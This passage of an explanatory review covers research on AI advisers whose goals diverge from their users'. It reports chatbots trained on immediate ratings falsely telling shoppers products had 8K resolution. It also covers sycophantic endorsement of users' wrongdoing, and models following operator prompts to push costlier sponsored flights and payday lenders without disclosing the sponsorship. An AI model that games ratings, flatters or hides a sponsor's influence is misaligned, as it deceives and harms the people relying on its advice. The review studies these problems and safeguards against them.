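Here s is a possible state of the world, and U(s) is the return on her decision if s is the true state. She assigns s the probability $p_{\text{chat}}(s)$ after the conversation, while p(s) comes from a source the conversation didn't influence. A chatbot can raise the first sum by making her too optimistic, even if her decision then turns out badly.

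Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. Liang and colleagues score a purchase that fails her requirement at −1, no purchase at 0, and the cheapest suitable product at 1. If the chatbot tells her the truth, she expects 0, buys nothing and gets 0. If it tells her that the cheapest set has 8K, and she is 90% sure it is right, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but she buys the set and gets −1. Training on the rating she gives before she discovers this therefore favours the false answer.

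Liang and colleagues cite Williams and colleagues (2024) and Wen and colleagues (2024) as earlier evidence that language models can earn reward in ways their designers didn't intend. They tested whether collecting the rating after the outcome, rather than before it, would remove the problem.

### Ratings given with hindsight

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot had access to a table of three options and their features, and the user had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user and rated the conversations, providing 10,000 comparisons for training in each setting. For one group of models, it rated the conversation straight away. For the other, it rated the conversation after a simulation showed whether the chosen option met the user's requirement. The second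 method is called *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS).

When the model was trained on immediate ratings, users' satisfaction rose during training but their actual benefit fell, ending below zero in the shopping task. When it was trained with hindsight, both rose. In one conversation, the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did, while the model trained with hindsight said that none of the products had it.

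Two hundred people then tried the shopping advice, half with each kind of model. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
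|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (at most 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that looked only at the first row would think the two chatbots were equally good. For the model trained on immediate ratings, participants' first ratings did not correlate significantly with how much they actually benefited.

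This is good evidence that the ratings were a poor proxy for benefit. The two training methods differed in when the rater judged the advice, and the false claims tended to be ones that pleased her. Ordinary error can't easily explain why benefit kept falling as ratings rose. The training contained no reward for sales, though someone who saw only the transcripts might suspect that goal, since the same false claims would suit a shop that wanted to sell as much as possible.

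The experiment also made the problem easier to see than it usually is. The models were small, another model stood in for the human raters during training, and each participant had a single requirement that a product either met or didn't. A simulation can rarely reveal the outcome of a decision about a job or a marriage in one sentence. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need more elaborate simulations.

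The simulated outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate, and can even come from the chatbot's own model of the world, as long as the simulation doesn't use what the chatbot told the user as input. Errors in the simulation then add noise or a fixed slant to the ratings, but the chatbot can't raise its ratings by making rosier claims. Hindsight ratings still don't solve the problem that Carroll and colleagues raised about judging an AI by a person's final verdict, which the AI may itself have shaped.

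### Advisers that agree too readily

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed something the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 general requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48% higher (apparently in percentage points) than the 39% rate for people. The researchers also selected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature.

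For the general requests and the harmful actions, these percentages include only answers that clearly endorsed or clearly rejected the action. The typical model took an explicit position on 885 of the 3,027 requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful actions, so the approval rate of nearly half for harmful actions applies only to those on which the models took a position.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in one of the Reddit conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The people whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right. They also rated their willingness to apologise or make amends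 about half a point lower. The effects in the imagined conflicts were larger.

Participants still rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Some described an agreeable model as "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view.

This pattern again suggests a poor proxy. If people give higher ratings to advice that hardens their position in a quarrel, training on those ratings will produce more of it. Cheng and colleagues didn't train any models, however, so they show that the incentive exists but not how much of the sycophancy they observed came from it. Liang and colleagues offer a little direct evidence. On a standard test, their measure of sycophancy went from 0.685 before training to 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training with hindsight. These differences are too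 small to establish how much training on ratings contributes to sycophancy.

The chatbot may also simply be wrong because it was given only one side of the story. But the Reddit readers had only that side too, and they still concluded that the author was in the wrong.

An agreeable adviser may well share the goal of some users, who want comfort after an argument and whose wish to come back could mean that they got it. This explanation fits less well for users who praised the model for its objectivity, since they apparently took its reply as a judgement on the dispute.

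The experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than from flattery making them surer. The tested models include GPT-4o and the Llama-3 family, which are several generations old, so the rates may not describe current systems.

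### Advisers told to favour a sponsor

When an adviser has a sponsor, its goals can conflict with the user's by design. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of booking assistant on a travel site. The *system prompt*, standing instructions that the site's operator writes and the user normally doesn't see, encouraged but didn't require the model to favour certain airlines that paid the site a commission. The user then asked for a flight, and the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and an otherwise similar one that cost little more than half as much.

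Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and chose the sponsoring airlines at random so that a model's bias for or against a particular airline couldn't explain the result.

In other tests, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight, wanted help with a maths problem, or was in financial trouble. The operator's prompt promoted study services in the maths test and payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, in the financial one. The table shows results for four of the models.

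| Model | Recommends the dearer sponsored flight | Brings up a sponsored flight without disclosing the sponsorship* | Adds a needless study service | Suggests a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 47% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% | 0% | 60% or more |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 39% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% | 25% | 0–1% |

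*As a share of the replies that brought up the sponsored flight.

The models rank differently from column to column, so no single measure of how much a model favours the company over the user would predict all four columns. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested a payday lender and was the least likely of the four to recommend the more expensive flight, but when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it almost never disclosed the sponsorship.

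Wu and colleagues tried to estimate such weights anyway. They told the models the user's wealth w and the commission rate c, and assumed that each model maximises a weighted sum of the user's benefit (weight β) and the company's (weight γ), with some randomness. If the sponsored flight costs $p_s$ and the other costs $p_n$, the log-odds of recommending the sponsored one are

$$\alpha+\beta\,\frac{p_n-p_s}{w}+\gamma\,c\,p_s$$

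The first term, α, is the model's tendency to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of the amounts of money involved. The second term makes a price difference matter less to a richer user, and the third makes the recommendation more likely as the commission grows.

Most of the models had a moderate or high α, meaning they gave some weight to the user's benefit. Their response to the commission was less consistent, and for several models γ was negative. This counts against the idea that they had adopted the company's profit as a goal, because a system with that goal should recommend sponsored flights more often when the commission is 20% than when it is 1%. They seem to have followed a suggestion to favour certain airlines without much regard for how much the company would earn. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model that already recommends the sponsored flight nearly every time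 has little room to recommend it more often when the commission rises.

Whether the system has the company's profit as a goal or just follows the company's instructions makes little difference to the person booking the flight, but it matters for predicting what happens when the instructions change. When Wu and colleagues told the models to serve only the customer, most recommended the sponsored flight less often, though many still sometimes did. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. No plausible goal explains that, so some of this behaviour is probably simple error.

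Recommending payday loans may also have been an error. The operator's prompt instructed the model to promote the lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit, so a model that recommended one to a person in financial trouble either misjudged that person's interests or ignored the condition. Claude 4.5 Opus received the same prompt and hardly ever recommended the lenders.

In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two of OpenAI's older ones, with 100 trials per model and test. The open-weight models recommended the more expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, with individual rates from 17% to 81%. When the user added a short request for a neutral comparison table before the recommendation, the average fell to 1.0%. For the two OpenAI models, it fell from 53.0% to zero. The models could evidently compare the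 flights, so ignorance of the prices doesn't explain their advice. A system with a firm goal of selling the sponsored flight would presumably have kept promoting it despite the request.

The same researchers report that the models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200 of theirs. Those figures are probably too high, because a program counted any reply containing a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as a promotion, even if it warned the user against one. Maier and colleagues checked 30 replies and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to show that. Even if all 30 were genuine promotions, up to about 10% of the counted replies could be false alarms.

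Measurement problems can also hide the effect. In an early version of one evaluation pipeline, the model used to classify replies was cut off before it gave a classification, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, while the original results implied about 65%.

These tests don't show whether the advice leaves people worse off. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* comes closer, with an experiment in which people chose books with the help of chatbots. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), chatbots told to push sponsored titles made the experiment's 2,012 participants choose those titles substantially more often than a search page did, but participants weren't significantly more likely to give up their book for a dollar.

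### What the providers promise

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for adult users in the United States on its free and low-cost Go plans. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that OpenAI optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user and that advertisements don't influence them. Anthropic chose to keep its assistant free of advertising, and *Claude is a space to think* says the company wants Claude to act "unambiguously in our users' interests".

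The prompts in the sponsorship experiments imitate a business that builds a product on someone else's model and adds its own instructions, so the results don't show that OpenAI or Anthropic has broken its word. OpenAI's promise about ChatGPT's answers doesn't extend to a travel site that uses an OpenAI model. Claude 4.5 Opus left out the sponsorship when the researchers gave it a travel site's instructions, despite Anthropic's decision not to sell advertising. A user therefore needs to know who wrote the system's instructions as well as who trained it.

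The promises also concern payment, so a company can keep them and still train its model on a poor proxy for helpfulness. If it judges helpfulness by immediate ratings, "most helpful" may come to mean most agreeable. The software developer Manton Reece writes in a blog post (2026) that once a company makes money from advertisements, it is hard not to optimise for more of them. This is a guess about the future, but a published principle can't guarantee that a company's incentives will stay the same.

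### Advisers given a payoff of their own

Sponsors and ratings leave some doubt about what a model is trying to achieve. Hasani Balyani and colleagues removed that doubt by giving models an explicit conflict of interest. Each model played the adviser in the game that Crawford and Sobel analysed. It saw the receiver's best action x, its own bias b and the payoff rule, then sent a short message.

The pre-registered test used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers later added four reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3), for a total of 39,569 messages. They left Llama out of the pooled results because 16.4% of its messages broke the required format. The table compares how much the messages revealed about x with how much they would reveal in the most informative equilibrium, on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the exact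 value of x).

| Bias b | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models gave specific numbers, usually the true number plus the bias. In the fruit shop, an adviser with a bias of 12 boxes would say "52" on a day when the best order is 40, whereas in equilibrium it could credibly say only "26 or fewer" or "more than 26". Asking the models to be honest or to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

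Whether this counts as honest depends on who receives the message. Hasani Balyani and colleagues used a statistical procedure as the receiver. It estimated each model's bias from the messages, subtracted it and recovered x almost exactly, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. But an owner who took "52" at face value would order 12 boxes too many.

The study shows how models behave when they are assigned a different goal, not whether training gave them one. The models may not have been pursuing the assigned goal either, since a model told that its ideal action is 0.52 may simply repeat that number when asked for a message. Misunderstanding could explain some of the older models' results, because they correctly stated both parties' ideal actions in only 39 of 60 checks. It is less likely to explain why the reasoning models also added the bias, since they stated both correctly in 41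 of 45 checks.

Some of the models could produce the equilibrium messages when told how many intervals the equilibrium has. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so less often, and the four older models almost never did. To test whether the models were recalling a textbook formula, the researchers gave them a number of intervals that was impossible for the given bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave the true equilibrium intervals in 9 to 35% of its messages, which suggests that it sometimes worked them out. No other model did this more than 2% of the time.

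The first analysis of these messages wrongly classified GPT-5.5 as a vague adviser, although it had stated the intervals to six decimal places. The decoding program had read "Interval 7" as the number 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as the number 0.51. The researchers found the mistake by reading the messages directly, and they report both analyses.

A larger limitation is that the models lost less by being open than they would have by being vague. Against a receiver that learns to correct for exaggeration, a model with b = 0.12 loses about 0.014 on average if its messages reveal x, and about 0.050 if it uses the equilibrium's two messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say the next experiment should use a setting where a vague adviser does better than an open one.

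## How a person can use advice when the adviser's goal is uncertain

A user usually can't tell what an AI adviser's goal is, so she needs a way to use its advice that works tolerably well whether or not it shares her goal. Dworczak and Smolin work one out for a person who knows the *alignment probability* α, the probability that the adviser reports truthfully. She assumes nothing about how it behaves otherwise and prepares for the worst it could do.

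### How much alignment is enough

Suppose that a prize is equally likely to be in any of N boxes. The adviser knows which one, and the user gets 1 if she opens it and 0 otherwise. If she picks at random, she gets 1/N on average. If she follows the advice, she gets 1 when the adviser is truthful, which has probability α, and at worst 0 when it isn't, so she gets at least α on average. Following the advice is therefore better when α > 1/N. This threshold falls from 1/2 with two boxes to 1/10 with ten.

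With ten boxes, even an adviser that is probably hostile can be worth following. Without advice she would lose nine times out of ten, so its lies would rarely make her lose when she would otherwise have won. A hostile adviser can make the advice worthless only by leaving all ten boxes equally likely to be the right one after every message. It can do this at α = 1/10 by naming each of the nine empty boxes equally often. At any higher α, no pattern of lies can cancel out the truthful messages.

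Dworczak and Smolin prove that the threshold always lies between 1/N and 1/2, where N is the number of possible states. Its position depends on what the adviser knows. Above 1/2, advice always benefits a person for whom any new information has some value.

Someone with only two options may need more than 1/2, because a small piece of information often won't change her choice. Take the strawberry manager, who earns 80 from the small order on any day, while the large order earns 240 on a busy day and loses 160 on a quiet one. Suppose that half of all days are busy and that the adviser knows which. She earns 80 by ignoring it. A truthful adviser would bring her 160 on average, and one that always recommended the wrong order would bring her −40. Following the advice is better when

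$$160\,\alpha-40\,(1-\alpha)>80,\qquad\text{that is, when }\alpha>0.6$$

If 90% of days are busy, she earns 200 by always placing the large order, and the threshold rises to about 0.86. She already knows most of what she needs, so a truthful adviser can add little and a hostile one can do a lot of damage. Dworczak and Smolin show that when a person has two options and no information of her own, she should almost always either follow every recommendation or ignore them all, and the threshold is never below 1/2.

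### Trust regions

A person who can respond by degrees has a better option than trusting everything or nothing. In the general model, the adviser reports a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. The person also has information of her own. She chooses the decision rule σ that maximises

$$V(\sigma)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{payoff}\mid\text{truthful reports}\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\min_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{payoff}\mid\text{reporting strategy }\beta\big]$$

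where β can be any way of choosing reports.

Dworczak and Smolin's main theorem is that every optimal rule is equivalent to one with a *trust region*, a set of beliefs that the person accepts at face value. If the report falls inside the region, she combines it with her own information by Bayes' rule and acts on the result. If the report falls outside, she acts as though the adviser had reported a belief at the region's edge, choosing the one that would give her the smallest loss if the actual report were true.

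The proof relies on a misaligned adviser being able to send any message. Such an adviser can trigger any response her rule allows, so the harm it can do depends only on what those responses are, not on which message triggers each one. She can therefore match responses to messages in whatever way works best with a truthful adviser, giving the best response to a report if her rule allows it and the nearest substitute if it doesn't. She then only has to decide how many responses to allow. Allowing more lets her make more use of a truthful adviser but gives a hostile one more ways to hurt her.

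Dworczak and Smolin apply this to a doctor who must decide whether to order further tests. The patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The doctor forms her own estimate, and an AI system that reads the X-ray reports a probability of illness. Truthful reports are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. For α above 1/2, the trust region runs from ℓ to 1 − ℓ, where

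$$\ell=\frac{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)(1+2\alpha)}-(1-\alpha)}{2\alpha}$$

| Alignment probability α | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | None (she ignores the system) |
| 0.75 | 36% to 64% |
| 0.9 | 24% to 76% |
| 0.99 | 8% to 92% |

The α = 0.75 case shows where the edges come from. Out of 100 patients, about 27 will get a truthful report below 36%, and their average chance of illness is 18%. A hostile system does the most harm by reporting a low figure for patients who are probably sick. This adds about 12 patients with low reports, and their average chance of illness is 75%. The average across both groups is then 36%, so the doctor is right to treat every such report as 36%.

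The doctor treats a report of 99% as only 64%, so she orders tests only if her own estimate is at least 36%. No report, however confident, can settle the decision alone. If missing an illness is worse than testing a healthy patient, the trust region moves upwards, and she accepts higher reports than before but becomes more sceptical of low ones.

Dworczak and Smolin recommend fixing such a rule in advance. A hospital could program the rule into the software, or send every extreme report to a second reader instead of replacing it with the edge value.

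### Objections to planning for the worst

The rule needs a value for α, and there is no obvious way to measure it. A good track record may not help much, since a hostile adviser may give good advice while the stakes are low, as in Sobel's model of credibility.

A lower limit on α is enough, however. Under any fixed rule, the guaranteed payoff V never falls as α rises, because truthful reports are at least as good for the person as the worst possible ones. A doctor who is confident that α is at least 0.75 can therefore use the 36% to 64% region and get at least the payoff it guarantees at 0.75. If α is really 0.99, she wastes some good information. If she can't justify a lower limit above 1/2, the model implies that she should ignore the system.

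An average over possible advisers may also do little to reassure a person who has only one. If she follows an adviser with α = 0.3 in the ten-box task, her chance of winning the first round rises from 10% to 30%. But if the adviser is hostile, she could lose every round for as long as she follows it. If she sees the results, she should lower α after each loss, which the one-decision model doesn't cover.

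Another objection to planning for the worst is that misaligned advisers are rarely as bad as they could be. A system that flatters its users or favours a sponsor still gives plenty of useful advice. Dworczak and Smolin reply that the person plans for the worst because she can't rule anything out, and that she needn't believe the system is trying to harm her. The resulting guarantee holds whether the system flatters her, favours a sponsor or simply makes mistakes.

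The worst-case rule makes a person discard some useful information when she knows more about the adviser's goal. If the fruit shop's owner knows that her software always adds five boxes, she can subtract five and recover the exact figure, even on days when that figure is very high or very low. The rule suits decisions where a mistake would be serious and she knows little about how the system might be misaligned.

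### Several advisers with different goals

A person may be able to consult several advisers with different goals. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* that competition among these advisers can serve her almost as well as a single adviser that shares her objective exactly, even if none of their goals is close to hers.

Their condition concerns the advisers' combined goals. Let $U_i(a,y)$ be adviser i's payoff when the user takes action a in state y, and let u(a, y) be hers. There must be weights $w_i$, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that for every action and state

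$$\Big|\sum_i w_i\,U_i(a,y)+c-u(a,y)\Big|\le\varepsilon$$

In other words, some weighted average of the advisers' goals must come within ε of hers. She doesn't need to know the weights.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers come from rival drug companies. Each adviser wants the patient to do well but also favours its own company's drug. Suppose there are two companies, payoffs run from 0 to 1, and each adviser's payoff is the patient's benefit, plus 0.3 if the doctor prescribes its company's drug. If the doctor always prescribes one of the two drugs, the average of the advisers' payoffs is the patient's benefit plus 0.15, whichever she chooses. Ranking the drugs by this average therefore gives the doctor's own ranking, and ε is zero.

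In the simplest version of the model, each adviser commits to a way of conversing with the user, who tries them all and then relies on the one that serves her best. Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, her payoff is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned adviser would give her. If it were lower, any one of the advisers could win her over by behaving like a perfectly aligned adviser, and the outcome would be the same whichever one did so. In equilibrium, none of them gains from this switch, so the weighted average of their payoffs can't rise. That average follows her payoff to within ε, so the switch can't raise her payoff by more than 2ε, which contradicts the assumption that she was more than 2ε short.

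The argument fails when the advisers share a bias. If the doctor can also prescribe nothing, an option that would hurt both companies, the average adds 0.15 to each drug and nothing to going without, and no choice of weights brings ε below 0.075. The guarantee then allows a loss of up to 0.15, and the patients at risk are those who need no drug. Similarly, if every developer trained its chatbot on immediate ratings, all the chatbots might tend to flatter, and consulting more of them wouldn't correct this.

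Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of imperfect advisers come closer to a person's goal. They wrote 100 variations of one prompt, each an attempt to describe the user's values, and had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios under each. They did the same for films, using the average ratings of real viewers as the user's goal. The best weighted combination had about half the squared error of the best single adviser for the moral scenarios and about a quarter for the films. For the films, a plain average did worse than the best single adviser. In a third test, combinations of nine language models matched individual Americans' survey answers better than any one model did.

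These results support the condition only loosely. The theorem limits the largest error over all actions and states, but the tests measured average squared error. The "user" in the moral test was also a language model, given the original version of the prompt.

The paper also simulates the competition itself, with up to six advisers and a handful of states and actions. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical limit. In most cases, adding a second adviser raised the payoff significantly.

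Real users and companies may not behave as the theory requires. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that the user has to draw the right conclusions from everything she hears, and that the advisers have to reach an equilibrium that is hard to compute even in simpler games. Their model also has only one kind of user. A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), extends it to users with different goals, each with their own set of weights.

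### When the adviser expects a second opinion

A person may also check an adviser's recommendation with her own AI assistant. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies how an adviser might respond if it can predict what the assistant will recommend. The adviser's owner can often make this prediction by asking the same popular chatbot the same question.

In their model, the person averages her own estimate with the recommendations she receives, giving more weight to the sources she trusts more. The adviser has a target for her decision, which may be the correct answer or whatever suits the company. Suppose the fruit shop's owner thinks she needs 50 boxes, and her assistant would also recommend 50. The supplier's software has a target of 60. The owner gives equal weight to every figure she has.

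If she never consults her assistant, the software recommends 70, and she orders 60, the average of 50 and 70. If she always consults her assistant, the software recommends 80 to offset the second opinion, and she still orders 60, the average of 50, 80 and 50.

If she consults the assistant half the time, no single recommendation works for both cases. The software's best compromise is about 73, and she orders roughly 62 boxes when she doesn't consult the assistant and 58 when she does. For a target g, an own estimate m and an assistant's figure s, Liu and Sinchaisri's general formula is

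$$\text{recommendation}=g+\frac{g-m}{k}+\Delta\,(g-s),\qquad \Delta=\Big(1+\frac1k\Big)\frac{p\,t}{(1-p)(1+t)^2+p}$$

Here p is the probability that she consults the assistant, k is the adviser's weight relative to her own estimate, and t is the assistant's weight relative to the other two combined. In the example, k = 1 and t = 1/2. The middle term corrects for her own estimate, and the last term counteracts the assistant.

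The adviser misses its target by the largest amount at an intermediate value of p (0.6 in the example). So a second opinion protects a person best when the adviser can't tell whether she will seek one. It also helps if the adviser can't predict the assistant's answer, for instance because the assistant knows things about her that the adviser doesn't. But if 60 boxes is the best order, the same unpredictability harms her.

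Liu and Sinchaisri's model takes the owner's weights as given, so she never wonders why the software recommends 80 when everything else points to 50. A real owner might, and after a few such recommendations she would probably trust the software less.

The researchers also ran an online forecasting game with 69 participants in a university course. Participants made a forecast, received numbers labelled as advice from a company's AI system, a personal AI assistant or both, and then revised their forecast. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand. When participants saw advice from both sources, their final forecasts reflected weights of about 0.35 on their own first forecast, 0.37 on the company's system and 0.28 on the personal assistant.

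In other rounds, participants had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal assistant's advice. They saw it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and 25% with a ten-character code, and 20 of the 69 participants never saw it. Even a small inconvenience can therefore remove much of the protection of a second source.

In the last part, the company's advice was sometimes off by exactly as much as the personal assistant's, but in the opposite direction. When it was, the average error was 24.9, compared with 30.3 when the company's advice was unadjusted. The difference could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5.

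### Disclosing the conflict

A simpler remedy is to tell people about the adviser's conflict of interest. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all conflict-of-interest policies include disclosure.

Experiments with human advisers suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people generally don't discount biased advice enough, even when they know about the conflict. Disclosure can also make the advice worse, because an adviser may exaggerate more to offset the expected discount and may feel morally free to do so because the client has been warned.

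Suppose an adviser earns a commission on the boxes a shop owner orders. If the adviser doesn't disclose the commission, the adviser recommends five boxes too many, and the owner follows the advice. If the adviser does disclose it, the adviser recommends ten too many, and the owner subtracts three. She then orders seven boxes too many, so the disclosure leaves her worse off.

Later work partly supports this. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) separately examined strategic exaggeration and moral licence as ways disclosure can increase bias. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran an experiment in which advisers with reputations to protect advised clients on the value of jars of coins. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

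Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. But a patient whose doctor mentions a consulting fee doesn't know whether the fee affected the prescription, so she can't tell how much to discount the advice.

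How far this carries over to AI advisers is uncertain, because software has no obvious counterpart to feeling morally free to exaggerate. But a company could adjust its system to recommend sponsored products more strongly once users began to trust those recommendations less, and training on sales might unintentionally have the same effect. Users also still face the problem that a label such as "sponsored" doesn't tell them how much worse the recommendation is than the best alternative. Asking for a neutral comparison gives them that information directly, and in tests by Maier and colleagues it almost eliminated sponsored recommendations.

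### Whether the freedom to ignore advice protects people

In theory, a person who is free to ignore advice can't do worse on average with an adviser than without one, because she follows the advice only when she expects to gain. This reasoning requires her expectations to be right on average. The shoppers in the experiment by Liang and colleagues were free not to buy, but those advised by the chatbot trained on immediate ratings did worse on average than if they had bought nothing.

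Experts can also accept a machine's suggestion too readily, a tendency known as *automation bias*. Dworczak and Smolin cite a study of breast X-rays by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in which incorrect AI suggestions made even experienced doctors less accurate, although they could see the images for themselves and had the training to overrule the system.

People may also change their minds because an AI system argues well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing how well AI systems and several groups of humans persuaded a total of 6,923 people. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated their agreement again. The table shows how much more each human group shifted opinions than a chat about a neutral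 topic did, and how much more the AI systems shifted them than each human group did.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the policies, done about eight hours of paid research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. Before the last round, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 people whom Hackenburg and colleagues assessed individually was reliably more persuasive than the AI. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on which group the human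 persuader came from.

The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to keep to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A user could therefore weaken an adviser's influence by asking for short answers, though the restricted AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world.

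In the final experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate their own money to Save the Children, so its influence extends to what people do as well as what they say on a questionnaire.

These results show that people who are free to disagree still change their minds and spend money after talking to an AI system told to persuade them. The results don't show that these changes were bad for people. The researchers had told the systems to persuade by providing information, and learning relevant facts may be a good reason to change one's mind. The researchers also didn't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. But the ability to persuade is equally useful to an adviser with a different goal, and an adviser that can out-argue a world champion can probably talk many users out of ignoring it. The AI's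 lead over humans was also larger among people who knew less about the issue, who are often the people who most need advice.

### Duties of loyalty

A duty of loyalty would address the adviser's goal directly, so users would need to be less vigilant. Lawyers and trustees already have a duty to act in the interests of the people they serve and not to profit from their position without consent. Extending this duty to AI advisers would mean placing it on the companies behind them.

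The law would have to specify whom the adviser must be loyal to. In the hospital example, an adviser loyal to the paying customer would serve the hospital against the patient's interests. The duty of loyalty would also have to bind every company that can shape the advice, including one that adds its own instructions to another company's model.

It would also need a standard for the user's interests. Satisfaction ratings are a poor one, as the shopping experiment showed. Later outcomes are an uncertain guide for advice on careers or relationships, which can change what the user wants. Loyalty to the user could not be absolute either, since some requests would harm other people.

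Sponsorship would be the easiest breach of loyalty to detect. A regulator could send a system the same request many times while randomly changing which product pays a commission. If the recommendations follow the commission, it is influencing the advice. Passing the test would rule out only that influence, and only if the system behaves the same way outside the test.

A duty of loyalty alone wouldn't stop a company from training its system on a poor proxy for what users want. Preventing that would take something closer to a duty of care, which would require the company to check how people fared after following the advice.
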